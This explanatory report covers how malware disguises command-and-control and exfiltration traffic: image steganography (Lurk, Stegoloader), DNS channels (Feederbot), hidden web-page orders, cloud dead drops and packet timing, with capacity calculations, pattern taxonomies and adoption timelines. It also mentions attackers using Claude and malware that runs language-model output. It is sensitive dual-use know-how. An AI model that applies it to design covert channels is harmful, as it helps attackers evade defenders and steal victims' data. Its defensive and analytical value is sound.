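# How malware hides its network traffic, and whether language models make hidden channels cheaper to design

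## What is hidden command-and-control traffic?

Malware is software that someone runs on another person's computer against that person's interest. It usually has to receive orders and send out stolen data. Command and control (C2) is the link an attacker uses to send orders to infected machines and get answers back. Hidden C2 traffic is C2 traffic that the attacker has disguised as ordinary network use. For example, an order may arrive inside a photograph, or an answer may leave as a document saved to a popular storage service. The malicious program on the infected machine is called the implant, and the innocent-looking traffic or file that contains its data is called the carrier.

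According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, attackers commonly imitate normal traffic to avoid detection. Their methods range from crude to elaborate, and somebody has to program each of them. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text and computer code in answer to a request. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the errors and try again with little human help. Whether either reduces the work of designing hidden traffic depends first on what that work involves.

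### An infected machine and its operator

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment and an implant starts to run on an office computer. The implant has to reach its operator. Implants usually open the connection themselves, because office firewalls tend to block incoming connections and allow most outgoing ones. To connect, the implant needs an address, which an analyst can extract from a copy of the program. Defenders can then block the address or take over the server behind it, so some malware computes a changing series of addresses. Even an address that nobody has reported can stand out if only one computer in the building connects to it, and does so every ten minutes through the night.

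The server then returns an order, such as to list the files in a folder or download another program. An implant can act only on orders in a format its author fixed in advance. If that format contains a recognisable sequence of bytes, security products can search network traffic for it. Specialists call such a fixed feature of known malware a static signature.

Uploading the result can expose the implant, because an office computer mostly downloads. The warning signs in MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), an entry on attackers who use popular websites for C2, include a background program that connects to a well-known site and then uploads a lot of data or uploads in a scripted pattern.

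Exfiltration, the removal of stolen data from the victim's network, is often the most conspicuous step because of the amount of data involved. A customer database may run to gigabytes, while a command to the malware fits in a line of text. Some organisations limit how much data may leave their networks, and MITRE ATT&CK records that attackers switch to other channels to stay under those limits.

An operator may run a single implant by hand, as a spy might, or thousands at once. A botnet is a group of infected machines, or bots, that one operator controls. In *The New Threats of Information Hiding*, Cabaj, Caviglione and colleagues (2018) explain that criminals use botnets to send spam and to flood websites with traffic until the sites fail. They add that observers can identify bots fairly easily from their C2 traffic, which is why botnet operators care so much about masking it. Every bot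 repeats the same pattern of contact, so a defender who recognises the pattern on one machine can look for it on others.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption makes a malware operator's messages unreadable to anyone without the key, but someone watching the connection can still see that a message was sent. Steganography hides the existence of the message. *Hidden and Uncontrolled* (Wendzel, Mazurczyk and colleagues, 2014) makes this distinction and notes that a sender can combine the two by encrypting a message and then hiding the result. Steganography also has legitimate uses. The paper gives the example of a journalist in a censored country, for whom an encrypted message may attract attention whatever it contains.

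Encrypted command-and-control (C2) traffic once stood out because encryption was itself unusual, Cabaj and colleagues write. Now that ordinary websites and apps routinely encrypt their traffic, encrypted C2 blends in. But encryption doesn't hide metadata, which shows who communicates with whom, when and for how long. This can be worth as much to an investigator as the content, or more, and an implant produces it every time it checks in, answers or uploads.

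Cabaj and colleagues sort hiding techniques by what they conceal. Cryptography conceals content, steganography conceals the fact of communication, anonymisation conceals the identities of the parties, and code obfuscation conceals how a program works. They place what they call traffic type obfuscation, which changes the visible characteristics of a network conversation, beside steganography. They say an analyst can see obfuscated material directly, even without understanding it, whereas steganography is meant to escape notice.

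Other papers mix these categories, which can change what their figures measure. *The Invisible Ink of the Android Malware World* (Umayya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports finding "covert channels" in roughly 288,000 of about 3.6 million malicious Android apps. But it uses the term for Tor, virtual private networks, proxies and similar tools, which pass traffic through intermediate computers so that an observer cannot see its true destination. Proxies alone account for 271,000 of the apps. The 288,000 figure therefore counts apps equipped to hide where their traffic goes and does not measure steganography.

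### Lampson's covert channels

The term "covert channel" began with a problem inside a single computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who uses someone else's program to process private data on a computer shared by several programs. The customer can prevent the program from reading data it shouldn't, but it is much harder to stop it from passing the data it legitimately receives to the program's owner.

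Lampson listed ways the program could leak the data to its owner. It could write a file for the owner to collect later, or encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to get a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program running at the same time could detect the changes in performance. Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on system load. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel and put files and other storage in a separate class.

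According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, security specialists later widened the term "covert" to include both storage channels and timing channels, and came to treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". In information hiding, two parties who are allowed to communicate hide forbidden content inside permitted content, whereas the parties to a covert channel, as Millen uses the term, have no permission to communicate.

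A storage channel works through something that one program can change and another can inspect. In a classic example from a technical bulletin for Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, one program fills a table that the whole system shares, and a second program, with lower authorisation, checks whether the table is full. Full can stand for 1 and not full for 0. By repeating this, the two programs can pass a message of any length without sending each other anything directly.

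Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens. For example, a program can send a 1 by keeping the processor busy for one second and a 0 by leaving it idle for the next. Another program on the same processor can read these bits by measuring how fast its own work runs. Timing channels are not always easy to distinguish from storage channels. Millen recalls that specialists could not agree how to classify a channel based on the movement of a disk's reading arm.

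Such channels are often slow, which offered some reassurance. Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate a little leakage might limit a channel's capacity, which is easier than closing it. US government guidance later treated 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage. Millen was not reassured by low rates, because the most valuable secret on a machine may be very short. At one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key leaks in under nine minutes.

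Both ideas apply to networks. A machine that may contact any one of 16 others conveys four bits by which one it chooses, since 2⁴ = 16, whatever the message contains. A machine can also convey information by varying the pauses between its messages, which is a timing channel. Wendzel and colleagues date the first research on network covert channels to 1987 and the first hackers' tools to the mid-1990s, and they credit Krzysztof Szczypiorski with coining "network steganography" in 2003. They also note that the US Department of Defense had by then redefined a covert channel as one that breaks a system's policy. Combined with Lampson's wording, this gives the term its general meaning of a path for information that a system's rules do not intend or allow.

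### Three practices under one name

Reports on malware use the word "steganography" for at least three different practices. Wendzel, Krätzer and colleagues (2025) complain in *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* that terms and concepts in the field overlap so much that researchers have sometimes reinvented the same idea. Distinguishing the three practices makes it easier to judge how common or how difficult hidden traffic is.

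Network steganography in the strict sense hides data in the traffic itself. Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each begin with a header containing addresses and other control information. A sender can place data in header fields that normally go unused, or encode it in the size of packets, their order or the gaps between them. In 2014 Wendzel and colleagues cited more than a hundred known techniques. They saw two advantages over hiding data in files. Traffic keeps flowing, so the sender does not run out of room as with a single picture. Organisations also store only part of their traffic, if any, which leaves investigators less to examine afterwards.

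Malware can also hide data inside a file sent over the network, most often an image. The packets themselves are ordinary, and the image still opens and looks normal. Cabaj and colleagues describe images that carried an implant's settings, the web address of its next component, or an entire malicious program. Malware can send stolen data out in the same way. In attacks on online shops in 2016, it hid customers' payment details in the shops' own product photographs, which the attackers then downloaded. Researchers use the term "stegomalware" for malware that uses steganography to conceal its code, settings or communications. The term therefore includes programs that hide only their delivery and then communicate openly.

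Malware can imitate or use a legitimate service without any steganography. An implant that imitates a service exchanges data with the attacker's own server and makes the traffic look like something else. The impersonation page of MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Obfuscation* (2020) lists implants that fake the opening steps of an encrypted web session, and others whose traffic resembles that of a messaging program. An attacker who uses a real service opens an account on one such as Dropbox or Google Drive and leaves commands there for the implant to collect. This traffic blends in because computers on the victim's network were probably already contacting the service before the attack, and companies seldom block such services. MITRE ATT&CK's list of malware that uses real services includes LAMEHUG, which contacts a hosted language model and runs the commands the model writes.

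Some methods don't fit neatly into one of these categories. DNS tunnelling carries other data inside the look-ups that turn internet names into addresses. The data is in the traffic itself, but the look-ups don't have to resemble normal ones. Cabaj and colleagues object to hackers calling covert communication in general "tunneling", because tunnelling wraps one kind of network data in another and conceals it only as a by-product. "Hidden traffic" is a convenient term that covers network steganography, hidden data in files sent over a network, and the imitation or use of legitimate services.

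### Which practice is most common

Most publicly documented cases involve files or legitimate services, though the exact shares are uncertain. The October 2025 version of the steganography page in MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Obfuscation* (2020) lists 13 examples. Nine are described as hiding data in image or PDF files, and none as using packet headers or timing. The impersonation page, updated in September 2026, lists 23 examples, and the page on two-way communication through web services, updated in May 2026, lists 56.

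These figures are rough because the entries mix malware, hacking groups and whole campaigns, and some names appear on more than one page. The figures also depend on how MITRE classifies its material. C2 over DNS is listed elsewhere in the catalogue, and the impersonation page includes malware that put its messages in web request headers, which a stricter reader might count as network steganography.

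The research literature mostly agrees with the catalogue. Wendzel and colleagues wrote in 2014 that most of their real-world examples relied on digital media, especially images. None of the attacks from 2011 to 2017 that Cabaj and colleagues describe in detail hid data in packet headers or timing, although they chose those cases as representative and did not count every attack. *Stegomalware* (2021) also reports that most such malware used image files, but that survey is about images, which may bias the result. *A Comprehensive Pattern-based Overview of Stegomalware* (Strachanski, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) is broader, covering 106 cases from 133 reports and including network steganography. It finds that malware authors use a small number of hiding methods, media types and protocols.

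Hiding data in network traffic is not rare. A chart in lecture slides by Mazurczyk (2020) divides carriers of hidden data into digital images, file structure and network traffic, with shares ranging from 28.1% to 40.6%. Network traffic therefore accounts for at least 28.1%, though images and file structure together make up the majority.

These counts also include only cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Cabaj and colleagues say that organisations are often reluctant to disclose steganography when they find it. Millen recalls that the subject was so sensitive that for years nobody answered whether anyone had maliciously exploited a covert channel outside the laboratory, until Bob Morris, a cryptographer who had worked at the US National Security Agency, said only "Yes" at a workshop. An analyst may also find a doctored photograph on a disk years later, but the gaps between packets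 are lost unless someone recorded them. For that reason, the public record probably understates network steganography, by an unknown amount.

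## How does malware hide its traffic, and what does hiding cost?

The hidden traffic that analysts have caught and described mostly travels in images, domain name look-ups, web pages or messages left on public services. Researchers have also hidden data in the timing of packets, though mainly in laboratories. One well-documented case of each is enough to explain how the hiding works and what an attacker gives up for it, which is usually speed and often reliability.

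### Data in images

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three bytes, one each for the amounts of red, green and blue. Changing the last binary digit of a byte, its least significant bit, shifts the colour by one step in 256, which the eye cannot see. A program can overwrite these last digits with a message, and another program written to use the same arrangement can read them back.

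Lurk, a program that installed other malware on its victims' computers, received web addresses this way. In the infection described in *Malware Analysis of the Lurk Downloader* (Stone-Gross, 2014), a victim visited a website that the attackers had compromised, and a flaw in an old version of Adobe Flash let Lurk in. Lurk contacted its server, which replied with a picture. Lurk recovered an encrypted web address from the last bits of the picture's bytes, then used that address to download a program that faked clicks on advertisements. Each byte of the picture held one hidden bit, so an 80-character address took up 640 bytes, or a little over 200 pixels.

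A researcher known as Kafeine had described how Lurk spread in February 2014. According to Dark Reading's *Attack Harbors Malware In Images* (2014), an investigator from the security company Dell SecureWorks discovered the role of the pictures while examining an attack at a customer's site. The company told Dark Reading that Lurk had infected some 350,000 victims in less than a year and earned its operators about a quarter of a million dollars in a few months. Stone-Gross called the picture technique "not very complex".

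*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Bureau and Dietrich, 2015) compares Lurk with two other families that used the same technique for different purposes. Gozi Neverquest, which stole from bank customers, hid a backup address in a favicon, the tiny picture that a browser shows beside a website's name, and used it only when its main servers did not respond. Secureworks (2015) found that Stegoloader, an information stealer, used a small first program to fetch a picture from a legitimate website and extract the main program's code from it. Cabaj and colleagues later wrote that the picture contained only an address, but the original analysis is clear that it contained code.

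Stegoloader stopped using this disguise once its main program was running. The program then exchanged encrypted messages with its server through ordinary web requests. The oldest copies Secureworks found had been submitted to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, at the end of 2013. They attracted little public attention for the next year and a half.

Some malware adds data after the end of the picture, where image viewers ignore it, instead of changing the pixels. *Information Hiding as a Challenge for Malware Detection* (Mazurczyk and Caviglione, 2015) describes how Duqu, a spying program that a Budapest laboratory discovered in 2011, sent out stolen data this way. Stone-Gross considers such additions relatively easy for security products to find. Malware has also continued to hide data in the pixels themselves. *Jolly Jellyfish* (2022), a report from Britain's National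 Cyber Security Centre, describes a downloader that took its code from bitmap images.

### Name look-ups

In a domain name system (DNS) look-up, a computer sends a name to a DNS server, which returns an answer. Answers can contain more than addresses, including a text field meant for human-readable notes. Someone who controls a DNS server can put orders for an implant in that field, and the implant can send information back in the names it looks up.

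In *On Botnets that use DNS for Command and Control*, Dietrich, Rossow and colleagues reported Feederbot, the first botnet that they knew to work this way. They found it in Sandnet, a research network where they ran malware samples and recorded their behavior. One sample was clearly active but seemed to have no C2 channel, so the team reverse-engineered it and found its orders in DNS responses. The server split each order into chunks of at most 220 bytes and encrypted most of the chunks. The bot requested each chunk through the domain names in its queries. Bureau and Dietrich add that some of those names imitated well-known ones such as google.com.

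The researchers watched Feederbot's servers for nine months. They wrote one program to decrypt the recorded messages and another that harmlessly imitated the bot to collect orders.

Feederbot followed the rules of DNS, but it sent its questions straight to the attackers' servers instead of the look-up server its host was set to use, which could reveal the infection. The answers also contained a lot of encrypted data, which has a more random mix of characters than normal answers. Dietrich and colleagues used such differences to examine more than 14 million look-ups by 42,143 malware samples, and found a second malware family that received commands over DNS. They concluded that covert communication is not necessarily harder to detect than open communication, because the disguise can create oddities.

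Feederbot was used for advertising fraud, but spies used DNS channels too. Bureau and Dietrich describe one in PlugX, a remote-control program that several Chinese groups used in targeted attacks. Analysts knew PlugX well, but hardly anyone had publicly documented this feature.

### Web pages and error messages

An attacker can easily hide orders in a web page's comments, which are notes for programmers in the source text that the browser does not display. Bureau and Dietrich describe a malicious tool that antivirus companies called Foreign, which spread other programs and helped flood websites with traffic. When Foreign contacted its server, it received a "404 Not Found" page with an order inside a comment.

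A person who opened the same address in a browser would have seen an ordinary error message. Bureau and Dietrich do not say how analysts first found the tool, but anyone who opened the page's source could see the encoded order. The attackers had used a standard encoding format and had not encrypted the order, which was for the bot to download a file from a certain address.

Criminals who spread the TeslaCrypt ransomware in 2016 used the same kind of error page, according to Cabaj and colleagues. An earlier program, Trojan.Downbot, took its commands from files that looked like real web pages or photographs. Mazurczyk and Caviglione link it to Operation Shady RAT, a long campaign of computer break-ins at institutions worldwide.

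### Messages left on public services

A dead drop is a hiding place where one spy leaves a package for another to collect later, so the two don't have to be seen together. Wendzel and colleagues use the term for hidden data that a sender stores on a third party's machine for the receiver to fetch. Malware that communicates through a public website works in much the same way, although the message itself may not be hidden. The malware and its operator never connect to each other, and each appears to be an ordinary user of the site.

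Cabaj and colleagues describe a case from early 2017 in which malware called Carbanak created a separate Google Sheets spreadsheet for each victim and used it for command and control (C2). Sundown, a kit that criminals used to attack the browsers of website visitors, put stolen information into pictures and uploaded them to an album on Imgur, an image-sharing site, where the criminals could collect them.

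Secureworks found this kind of division of labour when it analysed Stegoloader's add-on modules. One module searched for IDA, an expensive program that malware analysts use to study machine code, and stole it. The module uploaded the files to a legitimate file-sharing site and sent the download links to its C2 server, so the attacker's own channel had to carry only a few lines of text.

### Packet timing

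In the simplest network timing channel, a short pause between two packets stands for 0 and a longer pause for 1. The packets themselves can be genuine. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (Wendzel, Zander and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2006 experiment in which Shah and colleagues added small delays to the packets a computer sends while its user types in a remote session. Anyone who knew the code and could observe the connection could read the message from the delays.

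The network adds delays of its own, which can garble a message hidden in the pauses between packets. A busy router can turn a short pause into a long one. A lost packet removes a pause, and the receiver may then read everything after it out of step. Data hidden in a header field that the network leaves unchanged is mostly unaffected, because the normal machinery for resending lost packets protects the hidden data as well. Wendzel and colleagues therefore describe timing channels as always noisy and harder to use. They add that timing channels are harder to detect and eliminate, which explains why researchers persist with them.

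Judging by the public record, malware authors have shown less interest. Mazurczyk and Caviglione list 21 prominent examples of malware with hidden communication from 2011 to 2014. Antivirus companies found 13 of them in real use, and academics built the other eight as demonstrations. Nine of the 13 hid data in files. The other four, including Feederbot, used network traffic, but the descriptions of all four concern what the traffic contained. Regin, a spying program that had operated since at least 2008, put commands in cookies (small pieces of data that websites and browsers exchange) and in the messages that computers send to test whether another machine is reachable.

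All the examples that signalled through a device's shared hardware or settings came from academic research. In Soundcomber, for instance, one phone app passed secrets to another by changing the vibration or volume setting, which is a mobile version of the problem Lampson described in 1973.

### Capacity against concealment

A hidden channel carries its data inside ordinary files or traffic, which must still look normal. If a sender changes too many bits of each pixel in an image, the image shows visible flaws. If the pauses between packets become too long, they no longer resemble ordinary network delay. Mazurczyk and Caviglione use these examples to explain why a sender who wants to stay unnoticed can make only small changes and therefore send little data. They put the usual rate of hidden channels at a few to a few hundred bits per second.

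They give no measurements for the range as a whole, but the two experimental speeds they report are of the same order. One researcher sent data between smartphones at 9 bits per second using sounds too high to hear. AirHopper, a demonstration that made a computer's graphics chip emit radio signals, reached 100 to 500 bits per second at up to seven metres.

A 100-byte command, roughly a line of text, is 800 bits and takes 8 seconds to send at 100 bits per second. At the same speed, a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, takes about two and a half years.

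| Amount of data | At 5 bits per second | At 100 bits per second | At 300 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 100 bytes | 2 min 40 s | 8 s | 2.7 s |
| Document of 1 megabyte | 18.5 days | 22 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Database of 1 gigabyte | 51 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Archive of 1 terabyte | 51,000 years | 2,500 years | 850 years |

Real transfers would take even longer, because these times are for a channel that runs day and night at full speed with nothing going wrong. If a timing channel encodes one bit in each pause between packets, and the program sends ten packets a second, the channel carries at most ten bits a second. Repeating or checking the data to guard against errors slows it further.

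Millen warned that slow channels can still do harm when the secret is short. At 100 bits per second, a 12-character password leaks in about one second, while a million payment card numbers, stored as plain 16-digit text, would take 15 days. A slow channel can also move a lot of data if it stays hidden long enough. Regin remained hidden for about six years, in which time a channel running without a break at the same rate would move about 2.4 gigabytes.

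Not all hidden traffic is limited to a range of a few to a few hundred bits per second, and pictures can hold far more. At Lurk's ratio of one hidden bit per byte, a gigabyte of stolen data would fit into eight gigabytes of uncompressed pictures, which a fast connection could send in minutes. But an office computer uploading that many pictures would look suspicious. Over DNS, one of Feederbot's pieces was large enough for a 100-byte order, but a gigabyte would need about 4.5 million answers, each carrying one such piece. In both cases, the volume of traffic becomes conspicuous before the technique reaches any technical limit.

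Hiding traffic also takes programming effort. The two ends must agree on a scheme in advance, and Bureau and Dietrich warn that there is "a lot of room for design errors" in building one from scratch. They also say the designer still needs cryptography, since hiding a message does not protect it from tampering or from a reader who finds it. Feederbot's encryption, for example, carried over from one piece of data to the next, so losing one piece made the following ones unreadable, and its developers had to include check values to tell whether decryption had worked.

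Most malware authors have put little effort into hiding their traffic. In 2018, Cabaj and colleagues called the methods in use "often simple" and noted that academics already had better ones. They thought the defences of the time gave malware authors little reason to improve. They also expected criminals to prefer ready-made tools because custom ones cost more to develop. If someone built an advanced technique into a kit, its buyers would get it at little extra cost, so the expense of designing a hidden channel falls mainly on whoever builds it first.

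### How the data left in the ShinyHunters cases

Recent thefts show how much faster an ordinary route can be than a hidden one. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes criminals who used Claude in a series of break-ins. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. Moving that much data at 100 bits per second would have taken over 2,500 years.

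Anthropic lists six routes by which stolen material left its victims:

- consumer cloud storage, the kind of account that people use for their own files
- a private storage device, which the thieves reached through an encrypted network linking their own machines
- automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram
- temporary storage inside the victims' own cloud accounts
- C2 channels
- bulk requests to the interfaces through which a service normally supplies data to other programs

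Nothing on the list is described as steganography. Cloud storage and Telegram can count as hidden traffic in the broad sense, because they are legitimate services. The C2 channels may also have been disguised, but Anthropic gives no details of them. Most of these routes can carry far more data than a covert channel. Moving a terabyte in one day takes about 93 million bits per second, which many business connections can manage but which is nearly a million times the speed of a 100-bit-per-second channel.

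Extortionists also need less secrecy than spies. The thieves put the technology provider's data on a public website to pressure it to pay, so the theft only had to go unnoticed until they finished copying. In another case, they went from first access to bulk theft at an enterprise software company within hours. A spy who wants to read a ministry's correspondence for years has more reason to be careful. Yet the same publication describes a Russian espionage operation that handled hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it taken through plain exports of entire mailboxes.

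Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it combines several affiliates' routes without saying how much data went by each. The cases can't show how common steganography is among thieves, but they do show that very large thefts can succeed without it. The arithmetic suggests why a thief in a hurry would not use it. Slow hidden channels are much better suited to sending commands, passwords and encryption keys than databases.

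### A hundred techniques and eleven patterns

The academic literature describes many more ways to hide data in network traffic than the cases above, but a large share of them closely resemble one another. Wendzel and colleagues set out to measure this resemblance in their 2014 survey. They borrowed the idea of a pattern from architecture, where Christopher Alexander used it in 1977 to record solutions to recurring design problems, and from software engineering, which adopted it in the 1990s.

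*Unified Description for Network Information Hiding Methods* (2015) defines a hiding pattern as an abstract description of a hiding method, such as "put the data in the least significant bits of a header field". A technique also specifies the protocol, meaning the set of rules that communicating computers follow, and how to make the method work within that protocol.

The team collected 109 techniques from 1987 to 2013, starting with the publications covered by three older surveys and adding later papers that had many citations or seemed especially new. They grouped the techniques into 11 patterns and described each in a standard format that includes its name, its aliases, the situation in which it applies and published examples. Four of the 11 patterns accounted for 76 techniques, or 69.7%. Seven patterns place data in the traffic, and the other four use the timing, order or repetition of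 packets.

| Pattern | Principle | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved/Unused | Use a part of the message that normally has no function | 24 |
| Add Redundancy | Create extra room in the message and fill it | 21 |
| Value Modulation | Choose among several values that a field may have | 21 |
| Random Value | Replace a number that is supposed to look random | 10 |
| The other seven patterns | Vary sizes, sequence, losses, timing, speed, order or repetition | 33 |

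The counts describe a selection of what researchers published. Wendzel and colleagues chose techniques partly by citations and novelty. They left out methods that alter the content being transported, such as the sound in an internet call, and added a few ideas of their own so that every pattern had at least three examples. They pointed out that nobody had figures on how often each pattern occurred in practice. Strachanski and colleagues later partly filled that gap with a review of malware cases, which found little variety.

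Lurk, Gozi and Stegoloader all hid data in the least significant bits of images, although they used different image formats and Lurk encrypted its data differently from the other two. Lurk was used for advertising fraud, Gozi for bank fraud and Stegoloader for data theft.

The researchers have since redrawn the categories twice, so there are no longer 11. In *A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns*, Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues (2021) extended the scheme beyond networks to images, text and other carriers. They argued that changing the last bit in a picture is the same idea as changing the last bit in a packet header, and that a catalogue should list them as one.

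They also separated how a sender embeds a message from how the message appears to the receiver. In one of their examples, a sender transmits a particular value to a central server, which makes the server disconnect somebody else's computer. The receiver never sees that value, only a list showing that the computer has reconnected. A single label could not describe both ends of this channel. The revised scheme had seven main embedding patterns, several with subdivisions.

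*A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2025) revised the scheme again to cover all known fields of steganography, including data hidden in AI models. The tutorial by Wendzel and colleagues from the same year summarises the core of the taxonomy as two main types, with seven subdivisions. The sender either changes a value or state, or changes whether, where, when or how often something occurs. The number of main patterns fell from 11 to seven to two while the range of carriers grew. The count therefore depends heavily on how abstract the categories are, and if they are abstract enough, any new method will fit an existing one.

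The clustering of techniques in the original survey shows how researchers arrived at so many. One 2006 paper contributed ten techniques to the Add Redundancy pattern alone. Much of the apparent variety came from going through a protocol field by field, or from applying a known idea to another protocol. Wendzel and colleagues call the latter "pattern variation" and treat the protocol as mere context. Under their proposed test, a technique is very novel only if it requires a new pattern in the catalogue, and anything else is a variation. Ulm University, which hosts the pattern project, also describes research on judging the creativity of a hiding method by its novelty and applicability.

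By that test, new ideas are rare but do appear. Researchers added patterns after 2014, including one based on forced reconnections. A "new" hidden channel, whether devised by a person or a program, may be new only in using a field that nobody had used before. That can still matter, because a static signature written for one technique may not match another in the same pattern. Wendzel and colleagues concluded that defenders would need far fewer countermeasures if each one targeted a whole pattern.

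A hidden channel's novelty is also a poor guide to how hard it is to build. Moving an old idea to a new protocol can take days of work on formats, lost packets and errors, work that a catalogue of patterns doesn't record. A tool that reduced this work could make hidden channels easier to design even if it produced no new ideas.

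## How quickly have these techniques spread?

If programming effort limits the use of hidden channels, malware authors should start using one soon after somebody publishes working code for it. Sometimes they have, but the known delays range from about a week to about 14 years. It is harder to tell how common hidden traffic has become. Most counts show growth, but they measure different things, and researchers began to look for hidden data more carefully during the same years.

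### From publication to malware

The table gives dates for three techniques. The last column names a later case that probably involved different attackers.

| Technique | First public description or tool | First known use in malware | Gap | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in ping messages | November 1996 | October 1999 (Tribe Flood Network) | 3 years | Regin, made public in November 2014 |
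| Orders in DNS look-ups | September 1997 | August 2011 (Feederbot) | 14 years | PlugX, a program that several groups used, by 2015 |
| Code put into images with the tool Invoke-PSImage | December 2017 | December 2017 | About 1 week | A campaign that spread the Ursnif malware, by 2021 |

A ping is a short message that a computer sends to check whether another computer is reachable. Pings are part of the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which handles tests and error reports. In November 1996 the hackers' magazine *Phrack* published *Project Loki* by Alhambra and daemon9 (1996), which explained that pings could carry other data. The pair did not release their program at first. A version appeared the following September in daemon9's *LOKI2 (the implementation)* (1997), which daemon9 presented as a way to draw attention to insecure protocols.

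By October 1999, intruders were running Tribe Flood Network (TFN) on a large number of Unix computers they had broken into. They used it to flood other machines with traffic, and sent it orders in messages that looked like replies to pings. David Dittrich of the University of Washington analyzed the tool in *The "Tribe Flood Network" distributed denial of service attack tool* (1999).

LOKI2 could carry commands in DNS look-ups seven months before Pearson's *DNS Tunnel* (1998), the message that one popular history gives as the origin of the idea. Pearson posted the message to the Bugtraq security mailing list in April 1998, with a link to complete code. The history, daemon.be's web page *DNS Tunneling*, attributes the technique's fame to a talk that Dan Kaminsky gave at the Defcon hackers' conference in 2004.

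Feederbot, the first known botnet to receive commands over DNS, dates from August 2011. By then, the technique had been public for at least seven years, counting from Kaminsky's talk. Dietrich and colleagues soon found a second such malware family, so Feederbot may not have been the first.

Attackers adopted Invoke-PSImage much faster. The tool hides a script for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, in the pixels of an image. In his 2021 workshop talk *Stegomalware*, Luca Caviglione said that attackers used it in a malware campaign one week after its release in December 2017. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) also dates its first use by a threat group to the end of that year.

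Image steganography in general has no such clear starting point. According to Cabaj and colleagues, the first carriers computer steganographers worked on were digital media, especially images, so the technique was already old when malware authors adopted it. Caviglione thinks the malware trend probably began with Trojan.Downbot around 2006.

### How firm the dates are

The gaps could be too long or too short. Alhambra and daemon9 wrote that someone else, who wished to stay anonymous, had found the ping channel before them, so at least a few people had known of the idea for more than three years when TFN appeared.

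Malware can also operate for years before anyone notices. Caviglione listed when five well-known programs first appeared and when they were discovered. The delay was three years for Stuxnet and Duqu, five for Flame, six for The Mask and 11 for Regin, which he dates to 2003. Cabaj and colleagues date Regin's hidden activity only from 2008, so the length of its delay is in dispute. Caviglione chose these programs to show how long malware can escape notice, and ordinary malware is probably discovered sooner. Still, if some program had used DNS unnoticed for five years before Feederbot, the 14-year gap would shrink to nine years.

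Chance also affects which malicious programs analysts come to understand. When investigators first found TFN's programs on hijacked machines, they thought the programs were for eavesdropping or remote access. They learned what TFN did after they caught intruders installing a related tool and recovered the source code of both tools from a stolen account. Without that find, the first known use of pings by malware might be dated later.

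Researchers in network steganography seem to have overlooked TFN. In 2014 Wendzel and colleagues wrote that after the hackers' tools of the 1990s "it was only a matter of time" before malware used network steganography. Their example was Linux.Fokirtor, a program from 2013, but TFN had been sending orders in pings 14 years before that program. Wendzel and colleagues may not have known of TFN, or may not have regarded it as steganography.

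### Spies first, then criminals?

According to Cabaj and colleagues, hidden data first appeared in the most sophisticated malware, such as Duqu, Regin and Hammertoss, which was probably state-sponsored. Ordinary criminals then copied what had worked. Examples include Cerber in mid-2016 and SyncCrypt in August 2017, both of which were ransomware, malware that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. In both cases, a downloaded image contained parts of the malware.

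The discovery dates don't fit this order very well. A list by Mazurczyk and Caviglione, repeated in Caviglione's 2021 talk, puts Feederbot, an advertising-fraud program, one month before Duqu. KINS, a variant of the Zeus banking malware, follows in June 2013 and Lurk in February 2014. Regin did not become public until November 2014, and researchers found Hammertoss in July 2015.

The top-down account may still be right about when attackers first used the techniques, since Duqu dates back to 2008 and Downbot to about 2006. But analysts have traced the history of famous spying programs in great detail, and few would do the same for minor advertising fraud. Criminals might have hidden data just as early without anyone recording it.

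The evidence is better for a change around 2016, when hidden data appeared in exploit kits, which are ready-made attack packages whose buyers need little programming skill. Cabaj and colleagues name three kits that used steganography. They call two of them niche products and say the third, Sundown, brought the methods to more criminals. They also say that information hiding was "slowly becoming the de-facto standard" for ordinary malware. Their review can't support a claim that strong, because its hand-picked cases don't show what share of all malware used such methods.

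### A chart with three meanings

The best-known yearly figures come from the Criminal Use of Information Hiding initiative (CUING), whose members collected cases of malware that hides data and charted them for 2011 to 2019. According to Increment's *The mystery of steganography*, university researchers and Europol's cybercrime centre set up CUING in June 2016 to share intelligence, track techniques and raise awareness. The article put its membership at more than 90 people and organisations in 30 countries.

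The chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 20, but its users disagree about what the numbers mean. In Caviglione's version, the axis is labelled as the number of malware programs. In Mazurczyk's lecture slides from December 2020, it shows the percentage of identified malware that hides data. SIMARGL, a European Union research project that worked with CUING, described the chart as showing the proportion of known incidents involving such malware, compared with other types of threat.

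Under Caviglione's label, a bar at 10 would mean ten programs in a year. Under Mazurczyk's label, it would mean a tenth of the cases CUING collected, so the bars should add up to 100 and show only how those cases were distributed over time. Under SIMARGL's description, it would mean a tenth of all known incidents, which is hard to believe when specialists were struggling to get the technique noticed. The three therefore give different answers to how common hidden data was in 2019.

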